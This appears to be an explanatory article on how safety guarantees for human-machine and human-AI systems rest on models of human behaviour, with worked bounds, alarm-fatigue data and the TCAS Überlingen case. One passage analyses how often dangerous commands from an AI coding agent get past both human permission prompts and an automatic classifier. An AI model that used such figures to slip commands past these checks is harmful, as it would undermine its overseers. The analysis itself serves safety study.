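# How safety guarantees for human-AI systems depend on their models of human behaviour

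## What a safety guarantee for people and AI together assumes

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will not cause a stated harm, or will cause it no more often than a stated rate, together with evidence that an outsider can check. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have long had to produce such claims, and researchers have proposed the same for AI. In many of these systems, people do part of the work. A pilot flies alongside an autopilot, a nurse responds to a monitor's alarm, or a customer types questions to a chatbot. Whether harm follows depends partly on what the person does, so anyone who makes the claim needs a human model, which is any explicit account of how people will act that a proof, simulation or test uses in place of real people.

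*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) gives a simple example of a human-centred cyber-physical system (HCPS), in which a person and a machine jointly control something physical. A car intervenes only to prevent collisions. If it detects early that the driver is inattentive, a slight alert may be enough. If the driver does not respond, the car has to brake by itself. The machine is the sensors, the alert and the brake; the environment is the road and the other traffic; and the person is the driver. The property the engineers want to show is that the car never hits anything.

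Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, divide such systems in the same way and explain why some parts are harder to model than others. Engineers can model the machine because they are designing it. With effort, they can model the environment from knowledge of the domain. The person is considerably harder to model because the model has to cover behavioural, neurological, psychological and social factors that are hard to describe formally.

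### Proof, simulation and trial

Engineers can back a safety claim with a formal proof, with simulation, or with a trial on real people. For a formal proof, analysts describe both the system and the desired property in a mathematical language and show that the system has the property. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013), in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe two ways to do this. In theorem proving, an expert guides a program through a deduction from axioms. In model checking, a program automatically searches every state a formal model can reach, and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step path to the violation. This search can find strange combinations of events that no tester would think of. But each element added to the model multiplies the number of states, and in 2013 the techniques for continuous quantities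 such as speed could handle only about half a dozen of them, so a model of a driver has to be very simple to be checked this way.

A simulation runs the modelled system through a series of scenarios. It can include far more detail than a formal model, but it usually cannot cover every possible input, so a system that passes every simulated scenario might still fail in others.

A trial tests real people using the real system or a mock-up of it. Trials work for common failures, but rare ones can take too long to observe. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, gives the calculation for aircraft. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. If the design contains 100 potentially catastrophic failures, and none of them may occur in the life of the fleet, the rate of each must be no more than roughly 10⁻⁹ per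 hour. Random testing can measure software failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴. Rushby reports that a test campaign to reach 10⁻⁹ could take 114,000 years. These figures are for software alone, and trials with people are harder because people get tired and learn the test.

Inferring safety from a trial also assumes that people will keep behaving as they did during the trial. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, describes a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention by its test driver. Even if the car stays the same, the inference that it fails less than once in a million miles may no longer hold if other motorists get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

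### The conditional guarantee

A result from a proof or a simulation is therefore a conditional guarantee: if people behave as the model says, the bad outcome does not occur, or occurs with at most a stated probability. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the general pattern as an implication. With Ĝ for the property in the model, A for the assumption and G for the property in the world,

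(the model satisfies Ĝ) and (A holds) ⇒ (the real system satisfies G).

The assumption A links the model to a particular machine in a particular place. Without it, Ĝ is a fact about mathematics. For the human part of A, two forms are common. Write M for the machine, E for the environment and M ∥ E ∥ h for the two of them running together with a person who behaves in manner h. One form takes a set H of behaviours and treats them all alike:

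for every h in H, M ∥ E ∥ h never reaches a bad state.

The other takes a single model Ĥ that attaches probabilities to what people do:

the probability that M ∥ E ∥ Ĥ reaches a bad state is at most p.

In an invented example, a car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 39 metres to stop. The alert sounds 80 metres before an obstacle, which leaves the driver 41 metres, or a little over 1.6 seconds, to react. If H is the set of drivers who brake fully within 1.6 seconds, this calculation proves that the car never hits the obstacle with a driver from H. A driver who takes 2 seconds hits it at about 43 km/h, but this doesn't contradict the proof, because that driver is not in H.

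Adding an automatic brake that acts at 45 metres lets H include drivers who brake late or sleep through the alert, which makes the guarantee much more useful. But if pressing the accelerator overrides the brake, as a designer might want for emergencies, H has to exclude drivers who press it at the wrong moment, and the proof again depends on how people behave. As long as the person has any authority over the controls, some behaviours will probably have to stay outside H, because there may be no machine that is safe for everything a driver could physically do.

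The controller of Hajnorouzi and colleagues has a guarantee of this kind. They treat driving as a game in which the automation plays against the driver and environment, and search for a strategy with which the automation wins against every behaviour their human model (HM) allows. In their words, the strategy works "if the human behaves as captured by HM". They derived HM from a simulated driver rather than from observations of real drivers. They ran the simulation in ACT-R, a program that imitates human perception, thought and action in cycles of about 50 milliseconds, and had an algorithm condense the simulated driver's behaviour into a small state machine. The state machine can differ from the ACT-R driver, and the ACT-R driver can differ from people. Their method checks the finished strategy against the full ACT-R model, which can expose the first difference but not the second.

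Probabilistic models can start from records of real people. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes how researchers used machine learning to extract typical patterns of behaviour from a clinical dataset of insulin-pump users, then calculated how each pattern affects a patient's glucose. The accuracy of the resulting probability depends on how closely the patients in the dataset match the patients who get the pump.

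Guarantees for more capable AI have the same structure on a larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a guarantee relative to a world model, a mathematical description of everything the AI's actions could affect, and accepts that in many cases this model will have to include human behaviour. It says it is doubtful that a model of people could be both highly accurate and open to human inspection, and adds that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. It suggests using nondeterminism, which means listing what people might do without attaching probabilities, as the set H does. This keeps the assumption readable but does not determine how large the set should be.

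### A true proof about the wrong person

Rushby, who has spent a career on formal proofs, considers three sources of error in a safety guarantee: flaws in the proving software, mistakes in translating requirements and assumptions into mathematics, and requirements or assumptions that were wrong from the start. He thinks mistaken requirements are the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. Within the verification work itself, he ranks translation errors first and unsound proving software last, and he knew of no case in which a false theorem had gone undetected and been used in a larger argument. This is one expert's judgement from experience, not a count, but it points to the failure that matters here, a valid proof that relies on a wrong model of human behaviour.

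Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the models behind it fit the world and the system's purpose. A model checker does verification, so it cannot show that real drivers need 2 seconds. Bolton and colleagues point out that if a model is invalid, the analysis may find problems that the actual system does not have and may miss problems that it does have.

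The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made the argument in its most general form in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He begins with the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which on October 5, 1960 reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The designers' model of the sky did not include the moon, and a proof that the program met its specification would not have revealed the omission. Smith argues that a proof of correctness shows that two descriptions, the program and the specification, are consistent with each other, but does not show whether the model fits the world. He extends the point to simulations, since they are also built from models.

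Smith thinks that not much can be proved about actual human behaviour, which is a reason to design people out of any system one hopes to verify. But people prevented a disaster in 1960 by judging that an all-out attack made no sense while Khrushchev was in New York. A designer therefore has to choose between a system that is easier to prove safe and one in which somebody can overrule a mistake. The standard solution is to specify the machine relative to whatever its operators do. Smith dislikes this because one then proves only that the machine behaves as it behaves, not that it does what anybody wants.

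That objection is strong against a guarantee whose condition nobody examines. It is weaker if observation could refute the condition, as Li and colleagues require of an assumption. For example, timing drivers could refute "Drivers brake within 1.6 seconds of this alert", but no observation could refute "Operators act appropriately". *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025), on a verified team of pilot and machine, follows the better practice. It includes a case in which the pilot fails to give the expected feedback, and it notes beside one requirement that engineers should reconsider that requirement if the assumptions about the pilot change.

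Data from Li and colleagues suggest that people seldom appear in mainstream work on safety guarantees, even as an assumption. The researchers collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024, and sorted them with 637 labels. Their published percentages leave about 2 percent of the labels, or about a dozen, for human behaviour and equipment faults combined. They deliberately excluded research on human interaction, so the figure does not describe that field.

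### The kinds of human model

The human models in use range from a single number to a conversation partner. In roughly rising order of richness:

- A fixed response: the person does one thing after a set delay, such as braking 1.5 seconds after an alert.
- A task model: a hierarchy of goals, activities and actions that states what an operator does and in what order.
- A cognitive architecture: a program such as ACT-R or Soar that fixes general mechanisms of memory, attention and decision, in which researchers then write models of particular tasks.
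- A work-practice simulation: a program in which several simulated people and machines go through a stretch of work together, with its messages, movements and interruptions.
- A formula for choice: an equation that turns the value of each option into the probability of choosing it. In the Boltzmann-rational version the probability is proportional to exp(β × value), so better options are likelier and β sets how reliably.
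- An imitation learned from data: a statistical model or neural network that predicts a person's next action from records of what people did before.
- A language model in a role: a chatbot under instructions to act as a customer or a patient and talk to the system under test.

The list is only loosely ordered. A formula for choice can fit on one line, yet it applies wherever someone can assign values to the options, while a task model for a cockpit applies only to that cockpit. Any model on the list is a simulated user if it runs as a program and interacts with the system under test.

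Less can generally be proved about a system when its model of human behaviour is richer. Bolton and colleagues explain that in a task model, analysts have to insert human errors by hand or generate them by rule, and the model doesn't include their causes. In a cognitive architecture, errors can arise from the simulated thinking itself, such as when a goal is forgotten, so the analyst can see why they happen. But cognitive models are harder to build and may be more complex, though nobody had compared how the two approaches scale when the review appeared.

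Wang and Pinto's survey, which concentrates on aviation, gives an idea of how the field stood in 2023. Of the twelve formal models in their table, one can handle probabilities, three can represent what the operator believes, and none comes with an integrated tool. Simulation models handle time and probability better and have better tools, but they seemed unable to represent beliefs. Wang and Pinto found general-purpose models such as cognitive architectures laborious to build, "rather brittle" and unsuited to systematic verification. Simpler statistical models were easier to build but transferred poorly from one task to another. Most of the formal work concerned automation with a limited set of tasks. A more autonomous machine also requires modelling what the person thinks the machine knows, and the machine's estimate of what the person knows. The survey's tables do not include language models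 that simulate users.

### Workload, vigilance and trust

Much of the difficulty comes from hidden states, which are conditions of the operator that affect performance but that no instrument measures directly. Wang and Pinto cover mental workload, situational awareness (knowing what is going on and what matters), vigilance, boredom, complacency and trust. Dekker and Hollnagel have called several of these states folk models with little scientific support, while other researchers have defended them with a large body of experiments.

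Workload, for example, has no commonly accepted formal definition. Researchers infer it from performance, questionnaires or signals such as heart rate, and these measures often disagree. People put in more effort when a task gets harder, so their performance can stay level while their spare capacity runs out. Very low workload also worsens performance, perhaps because people get bored. An analyst cannot simply add the workloads of two tasks to get the workload of doing both, so someone typically has to collect new ratings for the combination. This is a problem for formal verification, which handles large systems by proving properties of their parts and combining the results.

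Operators' trust and complacency also depend on how the machine performs. Experiments have found that a temporary fault can erode an operator's trust even when it has no lasting effect on the system. Operators also miss more automation failures when the automation is more reliable. An engineer who halves the failure rate but keeps the old model of the operator may therefore overstate the gain, because the operator in the model still watches as closely as before.

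Hospital alarms show how far people's behaviour can be from a fixed response. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that the international standard for medical alarms counts an alarm as actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a time window that depends on its priority. In intensive care, less than 23 percent of alarms are actionable. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites false alarm rates between 86 and 99.5 percent, and 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Staff become desensitised, which is known as alarm fatigue. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive-care nurses, 38.9 percent of alarms got an effective response before the nurses were trained and 46.9 percent afterwards. The nurses silenced the others, ignored them, answered late,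 or switched them off without looking for the cause. Because so many alarms are false, much of this was presumably harmless, but *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration.

A modeller could lengthen the delay in a fixed-response model to account for the late answers. But no delay can represent a nurse who has turned the alarm off, because then the next alarm does not sound either. This is misspecification, a difference between the human model and real behaviour that no setting of the model's parameters can remove. A richer model could include switching off, but the modeller would then need to know when it happens, which varies from place to place. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a study of a neonatal unit with private rooms, found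 that a significant number of nurses said they responded faster when parents were in the room. An earlier study in a children's hospital had found that nurses responded faster when the parents were away.

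## How an error in the human model changes the guarantee

Every human model is slightly wrong, so an engineer needs to know how much a small error can change a conditional guarantee. The standard worst-case bound is the simulation lemma from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002, and Lobel and Parr proved the tightest version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

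Suppose a person acts T times during an encounter with a machine. In each situation, the human model assigns a probability to every possible action, and the real person has some actual probability of taking each one. The total variation distance between these two sets of probabilities is the amount of probability that must move between actions to turn one set into the other. If modelled drivers brake with probability 0.90 and coast with probability 0.10, while real drivers brake with probability 0.89 and coast with probability 0.11, the distance is 0.01. Let ε be the largest such distance in any situation.

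Now put the real person and the modelled person in the same situation. At least 1 − ε of their probability overlaps, so one can imagine linking their choices so that they take the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. If they do, and the machine and environment react in the same way, they face the same situation at the next step. They are still together after T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. One of them can have an accident that the other avoids only if they have separated, so

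|P_real(failure) − P_model(failure)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε.

If the human model is accurate to within one percentage point at each step (ε = 0.01), then over T = 20 steps the failure probability can shift by up to 1 − (0.99)^20, or about 0.18. If a simulation gave a failure rate of 0.001, the real rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.18. This argument alone therefore cannot support a claim of one failure in a thousand.

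Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the bound, so nobody can improve it without knowing more about the system. The human equivalent is a model in which the person never slips, when the real person slips with probability ε at each step and a single slip is fatal. The error grows faster if harm or reward accumulates over the encounter, because an early departure from the model can spoil all the later steps. *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration* (2018) derives a bound of this kind for a robot that plans with a learned model. For this bound, the required accuracy increases with the square of the number of steps, so a task twice as long needs a model four times as accurate.

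### Loose bounds and rare failures

The bound covers the case where every departure from the model causes an accident, but in most systems far fewer do. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static predicts the scene badly but is perfect for comparing plans, because the static doesn't affect any plan's outcome. Much of what people do around a machine presumably doesn't affect the outcome either. If a departure matters at only one of the 20 steps, and causes an accident there one time in ten, then an ε of 0.01 shifts the failure rate by at most 0.001. However, someone has to establish which step matters before using that figure.

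The simpler version, Tε, is also loose over long encounters. For T = 200 and ε = 0.01, it allows a shift of 2, although a probability can't change by more than 1. The exact expression gives 0.87. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to older proofs, which add another ε of misplaced probability at every step without subtracting what has already been misplaced.

An error in the human model matters most when failures are rare, because ε limits the absolute change in the failure rate. A shift of 0.01 raises a failure rate of 0.2 only to 0.21, but it raises a rate of 0.001 to 0.011, which is eleven times as high. Keeping the shift below 0.001 over 20 steps requires an ε of about 0.00005. Showing with 95 percent confidence that people take some unmodelled action less often than that requires about 60,000 observations in which nobody takes it. Real targets are often stricter than a failure rate of 0.001.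 *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects, and the target for aircraft is far stricter.

Comparing probabilities as ratios can give a much better bound. Suppose that no action in any situation is more than 1.01 times as likely as the model predicts. Any sequence of 20 actions is then at most 1.01^20, or about 1.22, times as likely as predicted, so the probability of failure rises from 0.001 to at most 0.00122. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) and *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) develop finer measures from such ratios, because the ratios capture errors in the tails of a distribution. However, the bound on the ratio must also hold for rare actions, and the ratio is infinite for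 any action that people sometimes take but the model rules out.

### Missing behaviour and wrong rates

Omitting a behaviour from the human model affects the guarantee differently from getting its frequency slightly wrong. If people do the omitted thing in a fraction q of encounters, and it leads to harm with probability h, the real failure rate includes an extra q × h. Running more simulations with the faulty model will not reveal this extra risk.

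Claude Code, a widely used AI coding agent from Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. A safety argument could use a human model in which the user reads each request and refuses the dangerous ones. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the requests, and almost half of the active command-line users had written rules that let some commands through without asking. In these cases the user never sees a request, so a more accurate estimate of how often users refuse would not fix the model.

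Even for users who do see the requests, the model's estimate of how often they catch dangerous ones may be wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent. An engineer who had assumed that people catch nine dangerous commands in ten would have expected 10 percent to get through, but 86 percent did. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check to replace these requests. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so people guarding their own projects may do better, though they would have to do much better to catch nine in ten.

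If the model has the wrong rate for some human behaviour, the error is the easiest kind to fix, because engineers can measure the rate and redo the calculation, as researchers have done with pilots' responses to collision warnings. The error does more damage when a machine also draws conclusions from the wrong rate. For example, an AI that overestimates how reliably people's choices reflect their goals can misjudge those goals.

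### Responses that depend on the situation

A calculation that uses the exact average response rate can still give the wrong result. For example, an alarm might be easy to interpret in one situation and confusing in another that is equally common. People respond more often to the clear alarm, but responding to the confusing one prevents more harm.

| Situation | Share of cases | Probability of a response | Risk removed by a response | Contribution to the benefit |
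|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear alarm | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Confusing alarm | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.100 |

The true benefit is 0.045 + 0.100 = 0.145. An engineer who knows only that people respond 65 percent of the time, and that a response removes 0.3 of risk on average, will calculate 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195, which is about a third too high. The difference is the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. With p for the probability of a response and r for the risk it removes,

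average of (p × r) = (average p) × (average r) + covariance of p and r.

Here the covariance is −0.05, because people respond least where a response would help most. Measuring the overall average more accurately would not reveal this covariance.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the same reasoning to a program that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. Its figures are invented but realistic in scale. The program fails to mark 7 percent of easy cancers and 41 percent of difficult ones. Readers miss 14 percent of easy cancers with the mark and 18 percent without it. They miss 40 percent of difficult cancers with the mark and 90 percent without it. If 90 percent of cancers are easy, readers miss 18.9 percent overall, whereas a calculation from the averages gives 17.5 percent. The second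 figure is too low because the program fails most often on the cancers where readers depend on it most. A designer would therefore gain more by improving the program on difficult cancers. Cutting its failures on them tenfold lowers the overall miss rate to 17.1 percent, while the same cut on easy cancers lowers it only to 18.7 percent.

How much a person adds as a second check on an AI also depends on the covariance of their errors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a person who spots 80 percent of hazards working with an AI that spots 70 percent. If their misses are independent, both overlook 6 percent of hazards. But at the same detection rates, the share that both overlook could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent, so the case for the pair depends on the paper's premise that AI errors are "entirely distinct" from human ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026)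 gives some support for that premise. People and generative models learn from different data by different processes, and altered inputs that reliably fool image classifiers influence people much less. The paper also acknowledges that separate teams of human programmers make correlated mistakes, which in one model result from inputs that are hard for everyone.

Anthropic's study allows a rough test of whether people and classifiers make independent errors, because its automatic classifier judged the same 1,053 commands as the testers. The classifier let 116 through. If the testers' refusals had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of these. They caught 6, so 110 commands got past both, rather than about 100. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some dangerous commands look harmless to both, so that a person adds less protection than the average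 catch rate implies.

### People who change once the system is in use

Engineers usually estimate a human model before the system is in wide use, and the system can then change how people behave. The testers in Anthropic's study refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. Behaviour can also change over longer periods. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without individual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more autonomy. Growing trust is only one likely reason, since the product also improved and users set it more ambitious tasks.

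Operators watch more reliable automation less closely, so improving the machine can leave the system no safer. Suppose a machine misses 2 percent of hazards and its operator catches 60 percent of those, so 0.8 percent get past both. Engineers then halve the machine's misses to 1 percent. If the operator now catches only 20 percent of them, 0.8 percent still get past both, rather than the 0.4 percent expected if the operator had kept catching 60 percent.

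The change can also go the other way. Strigini and colleagues note that readers of X-rays may become complacent about the program's marks or may become better at detecting its failures. They add that readers might not adapt at all, because cancers are so rare among screened patients that a reader may never notice that the program has improved. Complacency is therefore probably a bigger concern for systems that operators see succeed many times a day.

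He and colleagues handle the problem by dividing the environment in two. They treat weather and the behaviour of surrounding drivers as nearly independent of the system, so that engineers can estimate both from records. They treat whatever reacts strongly to the system as an adversary, and consider the worst behaviour that could reasonably be expected of it. The division is sensible, but putting surrounding drivers in the first group is doubtful if motorists adapt to self-driving cars, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests.

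### A system optimised against the model

All these errors would occur even if engineers designed the machine first and wrote the human model afterwards. But engineers often use the model to choose the design, and that choice introduces another bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because the chosen option is likely to be one whose value was overestimated.

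According to Smith and Winkler's correction to the article (2007), if three options are equally good, the estimate for the one that looks best is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose ten designs all have a true failure rate of 2 percent, and each simulated rate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. On average, the design that looks safest will appear to fail about 1.2 percent of the time.

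Part of that error is chance variation from a limited number of simulation runs, which the engineers can remove by simulating the winning design again with fresh random numbers. Another part arises because the human model favours some designs over others. Repeating the simulation doesn't remove this part, because the model favours the winning design every time. Only a comparison with real people, or with a differently built human model, can reveal it.

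An optimisation program can do more than pick from a list, because it can search for designs that score well because of the model's errors. The car in the previous section sounded its alert 80 metres before an obstacle, which left the driver just over 1.6 seconds to react. Suppose the modelled driver always brakes within 1.2 seconds, and the program's task is to minimise needless alerts without causing a collision. It will move the alert to about 69 metres, which leaves exactly 1.2 seconds. This removes the spare time that protected drivers slower than the modelled one, because that time prevented no collisions in the simulation.

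Dann and colleagues argue that developers normally train a simulator to predict well on average, while an optimised system's real performance depends on the worst error it can exploit. A simulator can be 99 percent accurate and still be wrong about one crucial step that the system learns to visit repeatedly. They propose training the simulator against an adversary that looks for the largest gap between simulated and real performance. This is one of several robust methods for reducing a guarantee's dependence on its human model.

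The simulation lemma also covers optimisation, but the bound doubles. Let b be the largest error in the estimated failure rate of any design. The best design may look worse than it is by b, and the chosen design may look better than it is by b, so the chosen design can be worse than the best one by 2b, as Lobel and Parr show. In the earlier example that is 0.36. This holds only if ε covers every situation the optimiser might create. Records of human behaviour cover the situations that earlier systems created, so they support the guarantee less the more the optimiser changes. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version of the lemma for models learned from data, which adds a term for how far the new system's behaviour departs from that of the system that collected the data.

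### Pessimistic errors and surviving rankings

Errors in a human model can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. If the response probabilities in the alarm example were reversed, with 0.4 for the clear alarm and 0.9 for the confusing one, the true benefit would be 0.245, and the average-based figure of 0.195 would be too low. Trials can also be too pessimistic. In the X-ray example, a trial in which 20 percent of the cancers were difficult, twice the share in practice, would give a miss rate of 23.5 percent instead of 18.9. A guarantee that is too pessimistic is safer than one that is too optimistic, but it can lead a hospital to reject a useful tool.

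A single model of human behaviour can underestimate a system's performance on some tasks and overestimate it on others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared people and language models in the role of customers of a retail chatbot. On tasks where the chatbot never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39 percent of the time with people. Selection probably explains some of this, because the researchers sorted the tasks by simulated success over only five runs, and the chatbot could not score lower with people on a task where its simulated score was zero. Across all difficulty levels, the averages were close, at 50 percent in simulation and 45.2 percent with people, because the errors partly cancelled.

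Many uses of simulation need only a ranking of systems, and a ranking can be right even when the absolute rates are badly wrong. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, when the options are two standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the right one 92 percent of the time but still overrates it by 0.21 standard deviations. *DIAL* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between simulated and real rates of problems across 14 chatbot configurations, but halving every simulated rate would not change that correlation. The 0.83 also comes from the best of several simulators, so it is probably somewhat too high, for the reason Smith and Winkler give.

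*AutoSim* (2026) used simulated users to rank conversational search systems and compared the results with rankings from the US standards institute NIST. Across twelve systems, the agreement was 0.66 on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), so roughly five in six pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings. Among the six systems closest in quality, the agreement was 0.87 on one year's data but only 0.33 on another's, and the lower figure could easily be chance. A language model that judged the relevance of the results without simulating a user matched the NIST rankings about as well, so the agreement is weak evidence that the simulated users behave like people.

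Rankings of systems stay correct only when the human model's error affects all the systems in a similar way. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) found that users simulated by a language model generally ranked recommenders correctly when the recommenders shared an underlying architecture, but were less reliable on a more varied set. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) recommends using simulated users for broad comparisons of models and checking claims about real people separately.

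The systems whose safety most needs comparing often differ in how much they rely on people. Suppose one car crashes whenever its driver ignores an alert, and another brakes by itself but fails in 3 percent of emergencies. The first car looks three times as safe if modelled drivers ignore 1 percent of alerts, but the second is safer if real drivers ignore 5 percent.

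## Aircraft collision avoidance and the pilot who responds in five seconds

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. Its safety depends on how often pilots follow these instructions, and radar has recorded their responses for years. Because the pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre themselves, TCAS needs a model of their behaviour to work out which instruction will help. The model assumes that a pilot waits five seconds and then does exactly what the instruction requires.

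*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes TCAS and the evidence on how it performs. Kuchar and Drumm both worked at Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT research centre that helped to develop the system. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and TCAS is a last resort for when that separation has failed. By 2007 more than 25,000 aircraft carried it.

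### How TCAS chooses an advisory

TCAS sends a radio signal once a second, and nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. It calculates their distance from the time the reply takes, and projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic". If the threat continues, they get a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, and a display shows the target vertical speed. The advisories are only vertical, because TCAS can't measure the direction to the other aircraft accurately enough to choose between a left and a right turn.

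To choose between a climb and a descent, the program projects one manoeuvre of each kind. Each projection assumes that the aircraft keeps its current path for five seconds while the pilots react, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until it reaches 1,500 feet per minute. It also assumes that the other aircraft continues in a straight line. The program picks the direction that leaves the aircraft further apart at their closest point. It then projects several target vertical speeds in that direction, with the same delay and acceleration, and picks the smallest change that gives enough separation, which is 400 feet in Kuchar and Drumm's example. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that they don't tell both crews to climb or both to descend.

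Suppose an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). If the crew responds in five seconds, the aircraft takes about 3 more seconds to reach that rate, gaining about 39 feet, and then climbs steadily. It is about 460 feet higher 25 seconds after the advisory. If the crew takes ten seconds to respond, the aircraft gains only about 335 feet in that time, which does not meet a 400-foot requirement.

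### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Russian Tupolev 154 passenger plane collided over Überlingen, Germany, although both had TCAS. All 71 people aboard died. Errors at the air traffic control centre had put the aircraft on a collision course at 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS advised the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. TCAS then strengthened its advisories to "increase climb" for the Russian crew and "increase descent" for the DHL crew. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the first advisories.

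TCAS can reverse an advisory if the situation keeps getting worse. A reversal would have told the Russian crew to descend, which they were already doing, and the DHL crew to climb, which they would presumably have done. Kuchar and Drumm explain why TCAS never issued one. When both aircraft carry TCAS, only one of the two units can start a reversal, and here it was the Russian one. That unit tested its climb advisory by projecting the climb that a compliant crew would fly, even though the aircraft was descending. The projected climb cleared the DHL aircraft until the last few seconds, so the unit detected no need for a reversal.

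This was misspecification, because no setting of the delay or acceleration would have turned the projected climb into a descent. A longer delay or a weaker acceleration would only have made the climb later or slower.

A better human model alone would probably not have prevented the collision. If the DHL unit had been in charge, it would have predicted the collision correctly, because its own crew was complying. But another rule prevented reversals when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, so that TCAS would not reverse just as two aircraft crossed in altitude. These two stayed within 100 feet throughout, and Kuchar and Drumm conclude that they would probably still have collided.

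Researchers funded by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic safety organisation, proposed two changes to correct both faults. First, TCAS would compare the aircraft's recent vertical motion with the advisory. If the two didn't match, it would predict the aircraft's path from its actual vertical speed instead of assuming the pilot would respond as expected. Second, TCAS would drop the 100-foot rule. With both changes, it would have reversed the advisories at Überlingen whichever unit was in charge.

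Researchers who monitored European airspace identified ten events, including Überlingen, in which one crew flew against its advisory, TCAS did not reverse the advisories, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. Eurocontrol estimated that such situations arose more than fifty times a year in Europe and could cause a collision there every four years. Lincoln Laboratory then simulated encounters in which one of two crews with TCAS does not follow its advisory. Among the encounters where the proposed change to TCAS made a difference, it increased vertical separation in 92 percent, prevented a near-collision in 22 percent and caused one in 2 percent.

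Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer report in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that the next version of TCAS, 7.1, can reverse an advisory when the aircraft carrying it is moving contrary to that advisory, if certain other conditions hold. Airliners still use this version. The system is less dependent on its model of the pilot because it uses the aircraft's measured motion, instead of a prediction about the crew, to decide on the reversal. But this only works once the crew has had time to respond, so the first advisory is still based on the assumption that the pilot will respond in five seconds.

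### What pilots do when they get an advisory

A radar near Boston recorded 1,725 advisories between June 2005 and January 2006, about one for every 116 flight hours. Kuchar and Drumm compared pilots' responses to climb advisories with the response TCAS projects. Only 13 percent of pilots began within five seconds and reached 1,500 feet per minute. Another 63 percent went in the right direction but later or less strongly, and 24 percent went in the opposite direction. The radar measured each aircraft's position only about every five seconds, so the 13 percent figure is rough. The 24 percent figure is more reliable because it depends on direction, not timing.

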